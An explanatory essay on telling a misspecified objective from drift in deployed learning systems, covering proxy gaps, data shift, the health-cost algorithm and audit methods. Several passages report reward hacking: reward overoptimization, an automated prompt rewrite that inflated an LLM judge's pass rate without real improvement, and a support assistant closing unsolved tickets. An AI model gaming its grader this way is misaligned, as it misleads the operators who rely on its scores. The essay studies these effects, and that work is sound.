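# How to tell a wrong objective from a drifting one in deployed learning systems

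## What makes an objective wrong, and what makes it drift

Operators usually keep changing a learning system after release. A video site retrains its recommender on last week's clicks. A bank refits its fraud detector as new chargebacks arrive (refunds a bank forces when customers dispute card payments). A language model provider replaces the model's weights or rewrites the hidden instructions sent with every request. Sometimes the system then behaves worse, as when the recommender fills with clickbait or the chatbot starts flattering people. To repair the system, operators need to know whether its objective was wrong from the beginning, whether a good objective has become outdated, or whether a change unrelated to the objective caused the problem.

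### Outcomes, models and configurations

The intended outcome is what the operator or the user wants the system to achieve. For a video recommender, it might be that people are glad a week later that they watched. Nobody logs that, so the operator trains or judges the system on the recorded outcome, a measurable signal such as a click, a chargeback or a thumbs-up. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the intended outcome as Y* and the recorded one as Y, and connects them with a "measurement model", an account of how the unobserved Y* gives rise to the observed Y.

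The trained model is the set of weights produced by fitting to the recorded outcome. Users interact with the serving configuration, which consists of those weights together with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), filters, settings, the routing that sends a request to one model or another, and the underlying software and hardware. An operator can change most of this without retraining. If the operator doesn't tell users about a change, it is a silent update.

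The proxy gap is the average recorded outcome minus the average intended outcome. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines it this way for language-model systems, as average proxy reward minus average true reward. The number means something only if both outcomes sit on one scale, and even then a gap need not be a fault. Suppose a signal always reads 0.2 too high. It still puts every pair of responses in the right order, so, as Wahi points out, picking the highest-scoring response cannot systematically make things worse. The harmful gaps are uneven ones, which overrate some responses more than others. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, accordingly speak of reward misspecification only where the proxy fails to preserve the true order of preference. (They also subtract the other way round, so their gap has the opposite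 sign.)

An objective is wrong if the proxy gap, the difference between its signal and the operator's intention, already existed when the operator adopted it. A drifting objective matched the intention at adoption but stopped matching it later, because the world, the users or the meaning of the signal changed. The distinction depends on when the gap first appeared, which may be long before anybody noticed it. Under a wrong objective, the average gap can grow for months even without any drift.

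### Shifts in the data

Statisticians describe changing data in terms of a model's inputs, X, and the outcome it predicts, Y. P(X) is how often each kind of input arrives, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome given the input.

- Input shift (or covariate shift): P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. In an example from the notes for Stanford CS 329S (2022), a course on designing machine learning systems, a marketing campaign brings in richer users, but users of any given income subscribe as often as before.
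- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the case of a disease that is commoner at one hospital than another, with the same symptoms in those who have it.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, and in the pure case P(X) does not. The same three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco goes from $2 million to $1.5 million when people leave the city at the start of the pandemic.

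The three rarely occur in isolation, according to *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform as data change over time. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures normal in healthcare.

X and Y both refer to logged data, so this notation has no term for the intended outcome. The probability of a click, given the viewer and the video, could stay constant for ten years even if clicks never had much to do with what viewers wanted. The terminology of shift can describe a recorded target that changes, but not one that was wrong from the start. This is part of the reason logged results alone cannot distinguish a wrong objective from a drifting one.

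### Five explanations for a change in behavior

Putting a date on each part of the proxy gap shows where trouble can enter:

gₜ = average of Sₜ(x, y) − Vₜ(x, y), over cases x from Dₜ and responses y from πₜ

S is the recorded signal, V the intended value, D the stream of cases and π the system that responds. Wahi's version has no dates because Wahi holds the task and the evaluator fixed to compare ways of optimizing. In a deployed system all four can change, and π can change for two different reasons, so there are five explanations.

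One possibility is that the objective was always wrong and stronger optimization exposed the error. In this case, only the policy π changes. The reward signal had misvalued certain responses from the start, but the early system rarely gave them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example. A system gives response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks fine on ordinary traffic because it correctly ranks A above B, and C rarely appears.

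Suppose the operator now draws n responses each time and serves the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n. With n = 1, the average true value is 0.74. With n = 4, it rises to 0.84, because A correctly gets a higher reward than B. With n = 100, it falls to 0.47, because most batches contain C, which gets the highest reward. The average reward keeps rising, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64. To users this looks just like drift, because the system worked and then stopped working, but only n has changed.

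Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for a given proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized responses have moved from the original ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization lowers it.

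Where the peak lies depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence the operator allows. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Whether a decline follows depends on the tails of the distributions, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). Optimization stays useful where the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, and can turn harmful where the error's tail is heavier.

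The inputs may have changed instead, so that only D is different. The CS 329S notes describe a hypothetical model that detects COVID-19 from coughs and was trained on recordings from quiet hospital rooms. It does badly when people cough into their phones in noisy places. Input shift can also worsen the effect of a wrong objective. If the signal misvalues only one kind of case, and more of those cases start arriving, the average gap widens even though the signal is no worse.

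The recorded signal, S, can also move because its meaning changed, even when the patients' bodies did not. Butler and colleagues call these changes definition-level shifts. When the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced Sepsis-2, the diagnosis moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, and the label "sepsis" came to cover a different set of patients. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

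V can also move because what people want can change. The CS 329S notes give the example of a search for "Wuhan". In 2019 the user probably wanted travel information, but soon afterwards the same query meant an interest in the outbreak. Such a change shows up in the logs as concept shift if people's clicks follow what they want, but it may not show up at all if they keep clicking out of habit. The deployed system may itself cause such changes, an effect that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses as performative drift.

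Finally, the operator may have changed the system. A new filter, a different route or a bug can move π for reasons unrelated to any pursuit of the objective. This explanation is worth checking early because it is common and easy to check. The Stanford CS 329S notes attribute a large share of apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards to internal errors such as faulty data pipelines, badly filled missing values or the wrong model version. The same notes cite a review by two Google engineers, Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, of 96 failures in a large machine learning pipeline, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning. That count includes faults nobody introduced on purpose, so it is weak evidence about deliberate updates, but it does support checking for internal causes before concluding that the world has changed.

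More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Wahi reports a production system in which an automated procedure rewrote the prompt to score better with a judge, a language model that grades outputs. The judge's pass rate for the quality of the system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. So the serving configuration had changed, and the change exposed a weakness in the judge. An engineer who looks only for what changed will restore the old prompt and leave that weakness in place.

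Different causes can also produce the same change in the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients, who are also the least likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes and nobody has recorded severity, the association between treatment and recovery changes too. The treatment then looks better or worse than before, even though its effect on a patient of any given severity has not changed.

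### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented wrong objective comes from commercial software that American hospitals use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product with rare access to its inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

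The intended outcome was health need, but the recorded outcome was medical spending over the year. The algorithm worked by that standard, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the difference in costs, including barriers to access, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

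A simulation estimated the size of the effect by replacing healthier White patients just above a cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A further experiment showed that the fault lay in the choice of label. The team trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Ordinary accuracy checks would hardly have revealed the problem, since each predictor also did reasonably well on the other two outcomes.

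The study did not directly measure whether the gap existed at adoption. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients at a given level of need, so it is hard to believe that cost was once a good measure of need and later drifted. One might also object that cost was never wrong, since the program exists partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the choice was reasonable, but argue that avoidable cost would have been a sensible label even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, because these programs mainly prevent acute crises and raise some other kinds of spending.

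### Target specification bias

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that a target can be wrong even when it does not substitute one thing for another, such as cost for health. Target specification bias arises when the labels measure a target in a way that does not match the decision makers' definition of it. In medicine, this usually happens because labels record what happened, whereas doctors want to know what would happen if certain things were equal.

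Tal's main case dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think anyone had miscounted deaths. A neural network predicted it well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). But a more readable, rule-based algorithm trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because doctors often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics low priority for admission.

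The doctors wanted to know the risk of death if every patient received the same care. The label recorded deaths under the care patients actually received, so it was a different variable from the target, even though both were mortality. Tal argues that even perfect labels are stand-ins for the quantity a decision depends on, and so rejects the view that a model has done its job if it predicts real outcomes accurately. That seems right for an admissions tool, because a decision not to admit patients with a low predicted risk would take away the treatment that kept their death rate low.

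The idea is broader than that of a bad proxy, and harder to act on. When a system uses cost as a proxy for health, a better label can fix much of the problem. But no record shows what mortality would be under equal care, so developers have to infer it using causal assumptions and clinical knowledge. Collecting more records of the same sort won't reveal the problem either, because, as Tal notes, the preferential treatment of asthmatics stays constant, so a second sample from the same hospital contains the same error.

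### Why the diagnosis matters

The standard response to a decline in performance is to retrain. Many companies retrain on a schedule, anywhere from quarterly to daily, and according to the CS 329S notes many still set the interval by gut feeling. Retraining is often a sound response to drift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a remedy for each kind of drift. For input shift, it weights each old training case by how much more common such inputs have become. For label shift, it weights each case by how much more common its outcome has become. If a concept shifts gradually, the chapter recommends continuing to train the existing model on new data. If the shift is abrupt, it recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch.

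Choosing the wrong repair wastes effort. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails after it is moved from one hospital to another. The investigators see that the inputs differ and reweight the data, but this helps little. The model actually fails because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

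When the objective is wrong, retraining can make a model worse. Training brings the model's predictions closer to the recorded outcome, but it does not bring the recorded outcome closer to the intended one, so a model that fits the recorded outcome more closely also reproduces its errors more faithfully. The health-cost study comes close to a direct test of this. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new cost predictor on the hospital's own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% under the commercial product. These figures come from different models and samples, so the drop may not be meaningful, but fresh local data did not close the gap. The bias also persisted at larger scale, when the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. Changing the label did reduce it. On the same infrastructure, an index that combined predicted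 health with predicted cost cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

More data helps with one kind of wrong objective. A reward model trained on a few thousand human comparisons is wrong partly because it has too little data, and Gao and colleagues found that larger sets of comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. This works when each comparison is a noisy but unbiased measure of what people want. More data doesn't help when the measurements are all biased in the same direction, as medical bills are when they are used to measure how much care people need.

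Even when the target has drifted, retraining helps only if the new data still reflects the intention. If doctors now want to predict sepsis under a new definition, the model will learn that definition from new records. But if chatbot users used to press thumbs-up for correct answers and now press it for friendly ones, retraining will teach the model friendliness, so the operator needs a different signal. If the operator's own update caused the decline, the first repair is to undo it, preferably before anyone retrains on logs from the faulty configuration.

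## Why logged results cannot separate the two

Suppose a company trains a support assistant to close tickets. The company wants problems solved, but the log records closures. The assistant closes 80% of tickets in January and 84% in June, and by June customers are complaining that their tickets were closed without their problems being fixed. These facts fit at least two histories, one in which closure was a bad target from the start and one in which it became bad later.

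| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed (logged) | 80% | 84% |
| Problems solved, if the gap was constant | 60% | 64% |
| Problems solved, if the gap grew | 80% | 64% |

If the gap was constant, the closure rate was already 20 points higher than the solve rate when the company adopted closures as the objective. In that case the objective was wrong from the start, and the assistant has improved a little since. If the gap grew, the two rates were equal in January, and the solve rate has since fallen by 16 points while the closure rate on the company's dashboard has risen by 4.

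The logs contain only the top row of the table, so they are identical in both histories. Ten times as many tickets would pin down the 80 and the 84 more precisely and leave the other rows blank. An audit of June's tickets doesn't help either, because graders will find that about 64% of the problems were solved whichever history is true. If v is the percentage of problems solved in January, the growth in the gap is

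(84 − 64) − (80 − v) = v − 60

So the gap grew if the assistant solved more than 60% of January's problems, and v is the one number the company doesn't have.

Some changes don't even show up in current results. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) analyzes a system with two possible actions that always takes the same one. If the other action becomes better, nothing in the log moves, because the response to the usual action is the same as before. Refitting on the log never reveals the change, however often the operator does it. A support assistant that always sends a help link would never log that phone calls had started to work better. (Fraud detectors have a similar problem, since they block the payments whose outcomes they would need to see.)

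### Grading January's tickets

The company can estimate v by drawing 400 tickets at random from January's archive and having people judge whether each problem was solved. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the audit's estimate will usually fall between 55% and 65%. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate will usually fall between 76% and 84%, well above the first range.

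For a difference this large, 100 tickets would probably be enough, but the full 400 help when the gap has grown by less. The company measures that growth by comparing two audits, so the errors of both affect the result. With 400 tickets graded in each month, the standard error of the change is about 3.4 points, so a gap that widened by 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Grading 1,600 tickets a month would halve the standard error to 1.7 points.

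The graders should record whether each ticket was closed and whether the problem was solved, because an average gap of zero between the two can hide a poor signal. Suppose the assistant closes 10% of tickets without solving the problem, and another 10% stay open after the problem is solved. These errors cancel in the average, but rewarding closures would still reward the assistant for closing unsolved tickets.

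It also helps to decide beforehand which results will count as drift. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) fixed their thresholds and decision rules before interpreting any results, because no single measure of performance separated the kinds of shift they cared about. When they tested the protocol by injecting artificial shifts into the data, it responded only to the larger ones, so a clean result can't rule out subtle drift.

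### What to keep at launch

All of this assumes that someone can still grade January's tickets. To calculate January's proxy gap later, the company has to keep a record of every input.

- **Cases:** a random sample of all tickets, including those the assistant left open or passed to a person. If the company samples some kinds of ticket more heavily, it needs to record the probabilities so that it can undo the imbalance.
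- **Responses:** the whole conversation and every action the assistant took, such as issuing a refund.
- **The recorded outcome and its rule:** if the software closed silent tickets after seven days in January and after two in June, "closed" has changed its meaning.
- **Evidence of the intended outcome:** the state of the account before and after, any later contact from the customer, and the company policy in force that day.

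*Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents keep up with changing business rules, passes a ticket only if all the agent's actions and the resulting account state are correct. It also distinguishes current rules from outdated ones. A grader who has only the transcript can't make either check. For example, a message confirming a refund looks the same whether or not the refund went through.

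Ordinary logging may cover much of the list. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, log the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call. But Nubank also masks sensitive fields and sets retention schedules to meet legal requirements. Records could disappear before anybody suspects a problem, so an audit sample may need its own retention period, agreed at launch.

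Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *proxymate*, a framework for checking proxy measurements at Meta, report that teams often had not logged the proxy ahead of time. The proxy and the outcome it stood for were often in separate data systems, and the teams had to reconstruct the keys that linked them.

### Today's graders and January's wishes

Even with a perfect archive, the people who grade it in June may apply June's standards. Written definitions of a resolved ticket vary considerably. In *SkillEvo* (2026), which draws on support conversations to improve AI agents, giving the user an actionable solution counts as resolution, but merely escalating the case or filing a ticket does not. The criteria in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) include the customer acknowledging the resolution before the call ends,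 even if only with an "okay" or "thanks". If a customer receives correct instructions and leaves without a word, the ticket would count as resolved under *SkillEvo*'s rules, but not for a grader who insisted on acknowledgement. A grader using the approach of *Context2Agent Bench* would check the account.

Grading old tickets by a new standard can make a drifting objective look like one that was wrong from the start. Suppose that in January the company counted a problem as solved once the customer had correct instructions, and 80% of tickets met this standard. By June it wants the assistant to carry out the fix itself. Graders apply June's standard to January's tickets and pass only 60%. The company concludes that ticket closure was always the wrong objective, but closure had matched what the company wanted in January, and what it wanted later changed.

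High agreement among graders does not show that their standard has stayed the same. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two graders who each pass 60% of tickets will agree on 52% by chance, so if they agree on 88%, kappa is 0.75. Gupta and colleagues treat values above about 0.8 as a sign that a quality label is well defined. But graders in June could reach a kappa of 1 if they all applied the same new standard. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues note that human labels also depend on who the raters are, the context and the wording of the protocol, all of which can change in five months.

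The company can prepare for this by grading some tickets at launch and archiving the grades with the instructions and reasons. If June's graders mark the same tickets without seeing the old grades, their disagreements with those grades give a rough measure of how far the standard has moved. It is rough because two graders would have disagreed on some tickets in January too.

### Dated evidence of intent

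If nobody graded anything in January, the company has to look for other records of what it and its customers wanted then.

Written specifications are the most direct evidence of the intended objective. Nubank keeps a separate version history for each of its agent's instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates and tool descriptions, so a reader can see what the bank asked the agent to do on a given date. These records don't fully capture what the bank wanted, because specifications tend to leave out whatever seemed obvious. A team that trains on closures may also have written its specification around closures.

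A team can improve this record with little effort by using what Guerdan and colleagues describe as the Oracle Test. The team imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. In the support case, somebody would probably point out that a model could be perfect at closing tickets without helping the people who filed them. Writing this down in January would show when the team had the concern, but not how large the problem was.

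Surveys from the time are very useful because customers answered them by the standards they held in January. But the mix of people who answered can distort the results. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction with its AI agent by handing difficult cases or frustrated users to human staff. The satisfaction score then covers only the easier cases the agent kept. A company comparing January's survey with June's needs to know whether the rules for handing over cases changed in between.

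Complaints can show that a gap existed, but they are poor evidence of its size because their number depends on how easy it is to complain. Repeat contacts are more useful. Suppose that 15% of the customers whose tickets closed in January came back within a week about the same problem, and that their tickets made up 12% of all tickets. Those tickets were closed without a solution. If the assistant closed nearly every ticket it solved, the gap was already at least 12 points in January. The company can then rule out the history in which the gap started at zero, and nobody has to reread a ticket. The bound depends on matching each return visit to the original problem, and it misses customers who gave up.

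### Models of measurement error

Statisticians have ways to correct a flawed signal if they know something about its errors. The model in Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, uses two error rates. Applied to support tickets, α is the share of unsolved problems whose tickets close anyway, and β is the share of solved problems whose tickets stay open. Then

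closed = (1 − β) × solved + α × (1 − solved)

To find α and β, the analyst needs two outside facts, which the paper calls anchors. An anchor can be a type of case that certainly has the outcome, a type that certainly doesn't, or the overall rate of the outcome. January's survey could supply the overall rate of solved problems. If that rate is 60%, and the company knows that solved tickets always close (β = 0), then α must be 0.5, which means the assistant was closing half of the tickets it failed to solve.

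The model requires error rates to be the same for every kind of case given the same treatment, and using it over time requires those rates to stay fixed. If α stayed at 0.5, June's 84% closure rate would imply that 68% of problems were solved. Subtracting January's 20-point gap instead gives 64%. The estimates differ because the first method holds α constant and the second holds the gap constant. Where the gap grew from zero, α rose from 0 to 0.56, so both methods fail.

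Error rates can also change because of what a system does. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues reanalyzed the health-cost data and found that cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of low-need patients outside the care program and 64% of those inside it. It failed to identify 39% of high-need patients outside the program and 13% of those inside. Patients in the program probably get closer attention, which costs money whatever their need. By the same logic, an update that makes a support assistant end conversations sooner could raise α even if the customers stayed the same.

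Correcting for a proxy's errors with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting. In a simulation where the proxy missed 40% of true positives, a model trained on the proxy was right 51% of the time. The paper's corrected model reached 74% when given the true error rates and 69% when it had to estimate them. When both error rates were 20%, there was little to correct, because equal error rates don't move the best cutoff between yes and no. The uncorrected model scored 75% in that case, and the corrected one scored 73% with the true rates and 67% with estimated ones.

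Another approach is to combine several flawed signals. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) treated health as an unobserved quantity reflected in costs, chronic conditions and other measurements. Adjusting the cost predictions for race reduced the racial difference in chronic conditions only slightly, while the model with several indicators reduced it substantially. The approach assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated once health is taken into account. A support team could combine closures, repeat contacts and survey answers, but one change to the closing rule might distort all three. The model also estimates whatever the indicators have in common, which may not be what the company wanted.

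### proxymate

The framework of Darmon and colleagues is useful here because it treats measurement error and distribution shift as separate sources of bias. Measurement error means that the proxy misrepresents individual cases. Distribution shift means that the new setting differs from the past ones, so that the old relationship between the proxy and the primary outcome (the one the team actually cares about) may no longer hold. Each setting is a "domain", which can be a time period, a country or an experiment. The checks run in order:

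1. Does the graded sample resemble the whole population? If not, the analyst gives underrepresented cases more weight. If a handful of cases would then carry most of the weight, the sample can't support an estimate for the population.
2. Does the proxy match the primary outcome on individual cases? The analyst can subtract a constant error or recalibrate a distorted score. A proxy that ranks cases badly needs replacing.
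3. Do the averages match? If not, the analyst can apply prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes the proxy's average over the full population and adds the average difference between the primary outcome and the proxy in the graded sample.
4. Has the relationship held across past domains? If it was off in a consistent way, the analyst fits a line from proxy estimates to primary ones and uses it for the new domain. If it varied unpredictably, the honest course is a wider interval.

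Meta's attempt to measure scams on a messaging platform shows why the first thing to check is how the sample was drawn. Darmon and colleagues altered the reported figures for confidentiality but say they preserved the relative sizes. Experts had labeled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, all from a review queue full of flagged content. Scams made up 31.9% of the labeled sample. Reweighting gave an estimate of 3.0% for the platform, but this was unreliable because the weights were so uneven. PPI without reweighting moved one proxy's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate. Meta rejected all three candidate proxies. A support team that audits only escalated tickets also has an unrepresentative sample.

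A proxy for customers' failure to pay, an outcome that takes more than 60 days to appear, did meet the framework's criteria. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the eventual effects, with a slope of 0.98, and had the same sign in 23 of them. The relationship did not detectably vary between experiments beyond sampling noise. Predictions for held-out experiments were still off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error, so the team uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive and waits for real outcomes when the size matters.

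Correction can also increase the error. Darmon and colleagues prove that PPI reduces the mean squared error only when the proxy's bias is larger than σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences and n is the number of graded cases. If 20% of tickets close unsolved and the two outcomes otherwise agree, σ is 0.4, and with 400 graded tickets the threshold is 2 points, well below the 20-point bias. But if 10.5% of tickets close unsolved and another 9.5% are solved but left open, the bias is only 1 point, while σ is about 0.45 and the threshold is about 2.2 points. The company would then do better to use the uncorrected closure rate.

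Passing a check is only limited evidence that a prediction is sound. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) studied experiments that predict a slow outcome from early signals, and tested an alarm that compares this prediction with an estimate corrected using the outcomes observed so far. On data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the prediction was off by 24.9% and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time, but the alarm went off in just 11% of trials. It caught the same kind of error in an advertising dataset of 14 million users. More data lets the alarm detect smaller errors, but in Chen's simulations it also meant that smaller errors were enough to make the intervals unreliable, so the alarm still missed some harmful errors at both sample sizes tested.

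For the support company, it matters which domain the correction comes from. Suppose it grades January's tickets, skips the June audit and uses January's errors to correct June's closures. If the gap was constant at 20 points, the correction gives the right answer, 84 − 20 = 64%. If the gap grew from zero to 20 points, January's audit found no error, so the correction gives 84%, which is 20 points too high. The method works only if the gap did not change, but the company was trying to find out whether it had.

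### Estimate-level adjustment

With several past audits, a company can at least measure how much the gap tends to vary. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) assume that the proxy's bias in each domain is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance γ². Their method needs only a summary from each domain, so it works even after the individual records are gone.

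The analyst takes the difference between the proxy estimate and the primary estimate in each past domain. The average of these differences estimates ρ. Their variance, minus the part that sampling error would produce anyway, estimates γ², with negative results set to zero. The 95% interval for the primary outcome in a new domain is then

proxy estimate − ρ ± 1.96 × √(s² + γ²)

where s is the standard error of the new proxy estimate. When there are few past domains, ρ and γ² are themselves uncertain, and the paper recommends repeatedly resampling the domains to carry that uncertainty into the interval.

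The two parameters roughly match the distinction between a wrong objective and a drifting one. Suppose five past audits of 400 tickets each found gaps of 18, 22, 19, 21 and 20 points. The average is 20, and the gaps vary less than sampling error alone would explain, so γ² is zero. If the audits go back to launch, this pattern fits a wrong objective. Gaps of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points give an average of 10 and a γ of about 6.9, which points to drift.

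But the method ignores the order of the audits. From the rising series, with 84% of tickets now closed, it would predict that 74% of problems are solved, give or take 14 points. If the next gap is 25 points, as the trend suggests, the true figure is 59%, just below the interval. The paper's extension, which gives recent domains more weight, would help. But a weighted average of past gaps can never exceed the largest one, so the central estimate would still lag behind a steady trend.

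In simulations, intervals from the raw proxy contained the true value too rarely in every setting. Ordinary PPI did better at first, but under drift its coverage got worse as the samples grew, because the intervals shrank around a still-biased estimate. The adjustment made coverage much steadier. With only five domains, coverage could still be too low when the bias was severe, though resampling the domains reduced the shortfall.

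Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues also tried their adjustment on two sets of real data. In the first, a classifier estimated the share of toxic comments at 25 online publications. Its 95% intervals overlapped those from human labels 64% of the time before adjustment and 96% after, but their average width grew from 0.5 to 1.3 times that of the human-label intervals. In the second, a collection of experiments with slow outcomes, overlap rose from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is a fairly easy test to pass. Two independent 95% intervals of equal width overlap more than 99% of the time if both come from unbiased estimates of the same quantity, and very wide intervals overlap with almost anything. The results still show that the unadjusted proxy intervals were badly overconfident.

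None of this protects against a change unlike those in the past, as the paper acknowledges. If the support company had audited five months in a row and found no gap each time, ρ and γ² would both be zero. When closures then stopped tracking solved problems in June, the method would still report that about 84% of problems were solved, and the long clean record would make the interval very narrow even though the estimate was wrong.

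A fresh audit would expose the error. If the company graded 400 June tickets, it would find about 64% solved, far outside the interval predicted from the earlier audits, and could conclude that the gap had opened since the last of those audits. The adjustment can therefore help a company decide how often to audit, and it gives a definite prediction to test with each new audit, but the company still has to grade the tickets.

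## Comparing model versions, time periods and grading standards

An audit can show that a system's results have got worse without showing why. Between January and June, a company may have replaced the model behind its support assistant, received a different mix of questions and rewritten its grading rules. Comparing January's score with June's mixes the effects of all three. To separate them, the company can run the old and new models on both months' questions and grade every reply under both sets of rules. This gives eight scores, and comparing two that differ only in the model, the questions or the rules shows the effect of that one change.

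### Running the crossed comparison

Suppose the assistant answers billing questions, and its score is the percentage of replies that pass. In January a reply passed if everything in it was correct. Since May it has also had to tell the customer what to do next. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of January's questions and another of June's, with everything the assistant could see at the time, such as the customer's account and that day's price list.
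2. Run every question through both models, keeping the system prompt, settings and tools the same. This is possible only if someone has kept the old model available.
3. Remove the dates and model names, shuffle the replies, and have the same people grade each one by both standards.
4. Compare the old model's fresh replies to January's questions with the replies it actually gave in January. If the scores differ by more than chance, the company hasn't fully restored the old setup, and something other than the model may be affecting the results.

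If the system prompt changed on the same day as the model, the company can test the two together or separately. Testing them separately doubles the number of scores to 16.

Under the old standard, the results are:

| | January's questions | June's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 82 |
| New model | 88 | 74 |

The score fell by 16 points, from 90 for the old model in January to 74 for the new one in June. Replacing the model lowers the score by 2 points on January's questions and by 8 on June's. Moving from January's questions to June's lowers the old model's score by 8 points and the new model's by 14. So the table doesn't give the company a single effect for either change, since each effect depends on the other change.

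If the effects simply added up, the new model would score 90 − 2 − 8 = 80 on June's questions. It scores 74, and the difference is the interaction:

74 − 88 − 82 + 90 = −6

The new model is especially weak on the kinds of questions that had become more common by June. A test on archived January questions before the release would have shown a loss of only 2 points.

The Shapley value offers a way to divide the 16 points between the two changes. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The company considers every order in which the changes could have happened, notes how far the score moves at each change, and averages over the orders. With two changes there are two orders:

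model: ½ × [(88 − 90) + (74 − 82)] = −5

inputs: ½ × [(82 − 90) + (74 − 88)] = −11

The shares add up to the full fall because each change's share includes half of the interaction, or 3 points. This equal split is only a convention, so the company should keep the four scores alongside the shares.

The interaction is also harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of all four scores. If the company drew 400 separate questions for each cell of the table, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, too large to tell −6 from zero with much confidence. The company can reduce the error by giving both models the same questions. If one model passes and the other fails on 8% of January's questions and 16% of June's, the standard error is about 2.4 points.

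### When the grading standard changes

Suppose the company regrades the old model's January replies by the new standard, and the score drops from 90 to 75. The model and the questions are the same, so the 15-point drop comes from the new standard. In 15% of the replies, the assistant gave correct information but didn't tell the customer what to do next. If the dashboard had switched standards in May without regrading older replies, it would have shown a sudden decline even if the assistant hadn't changed.

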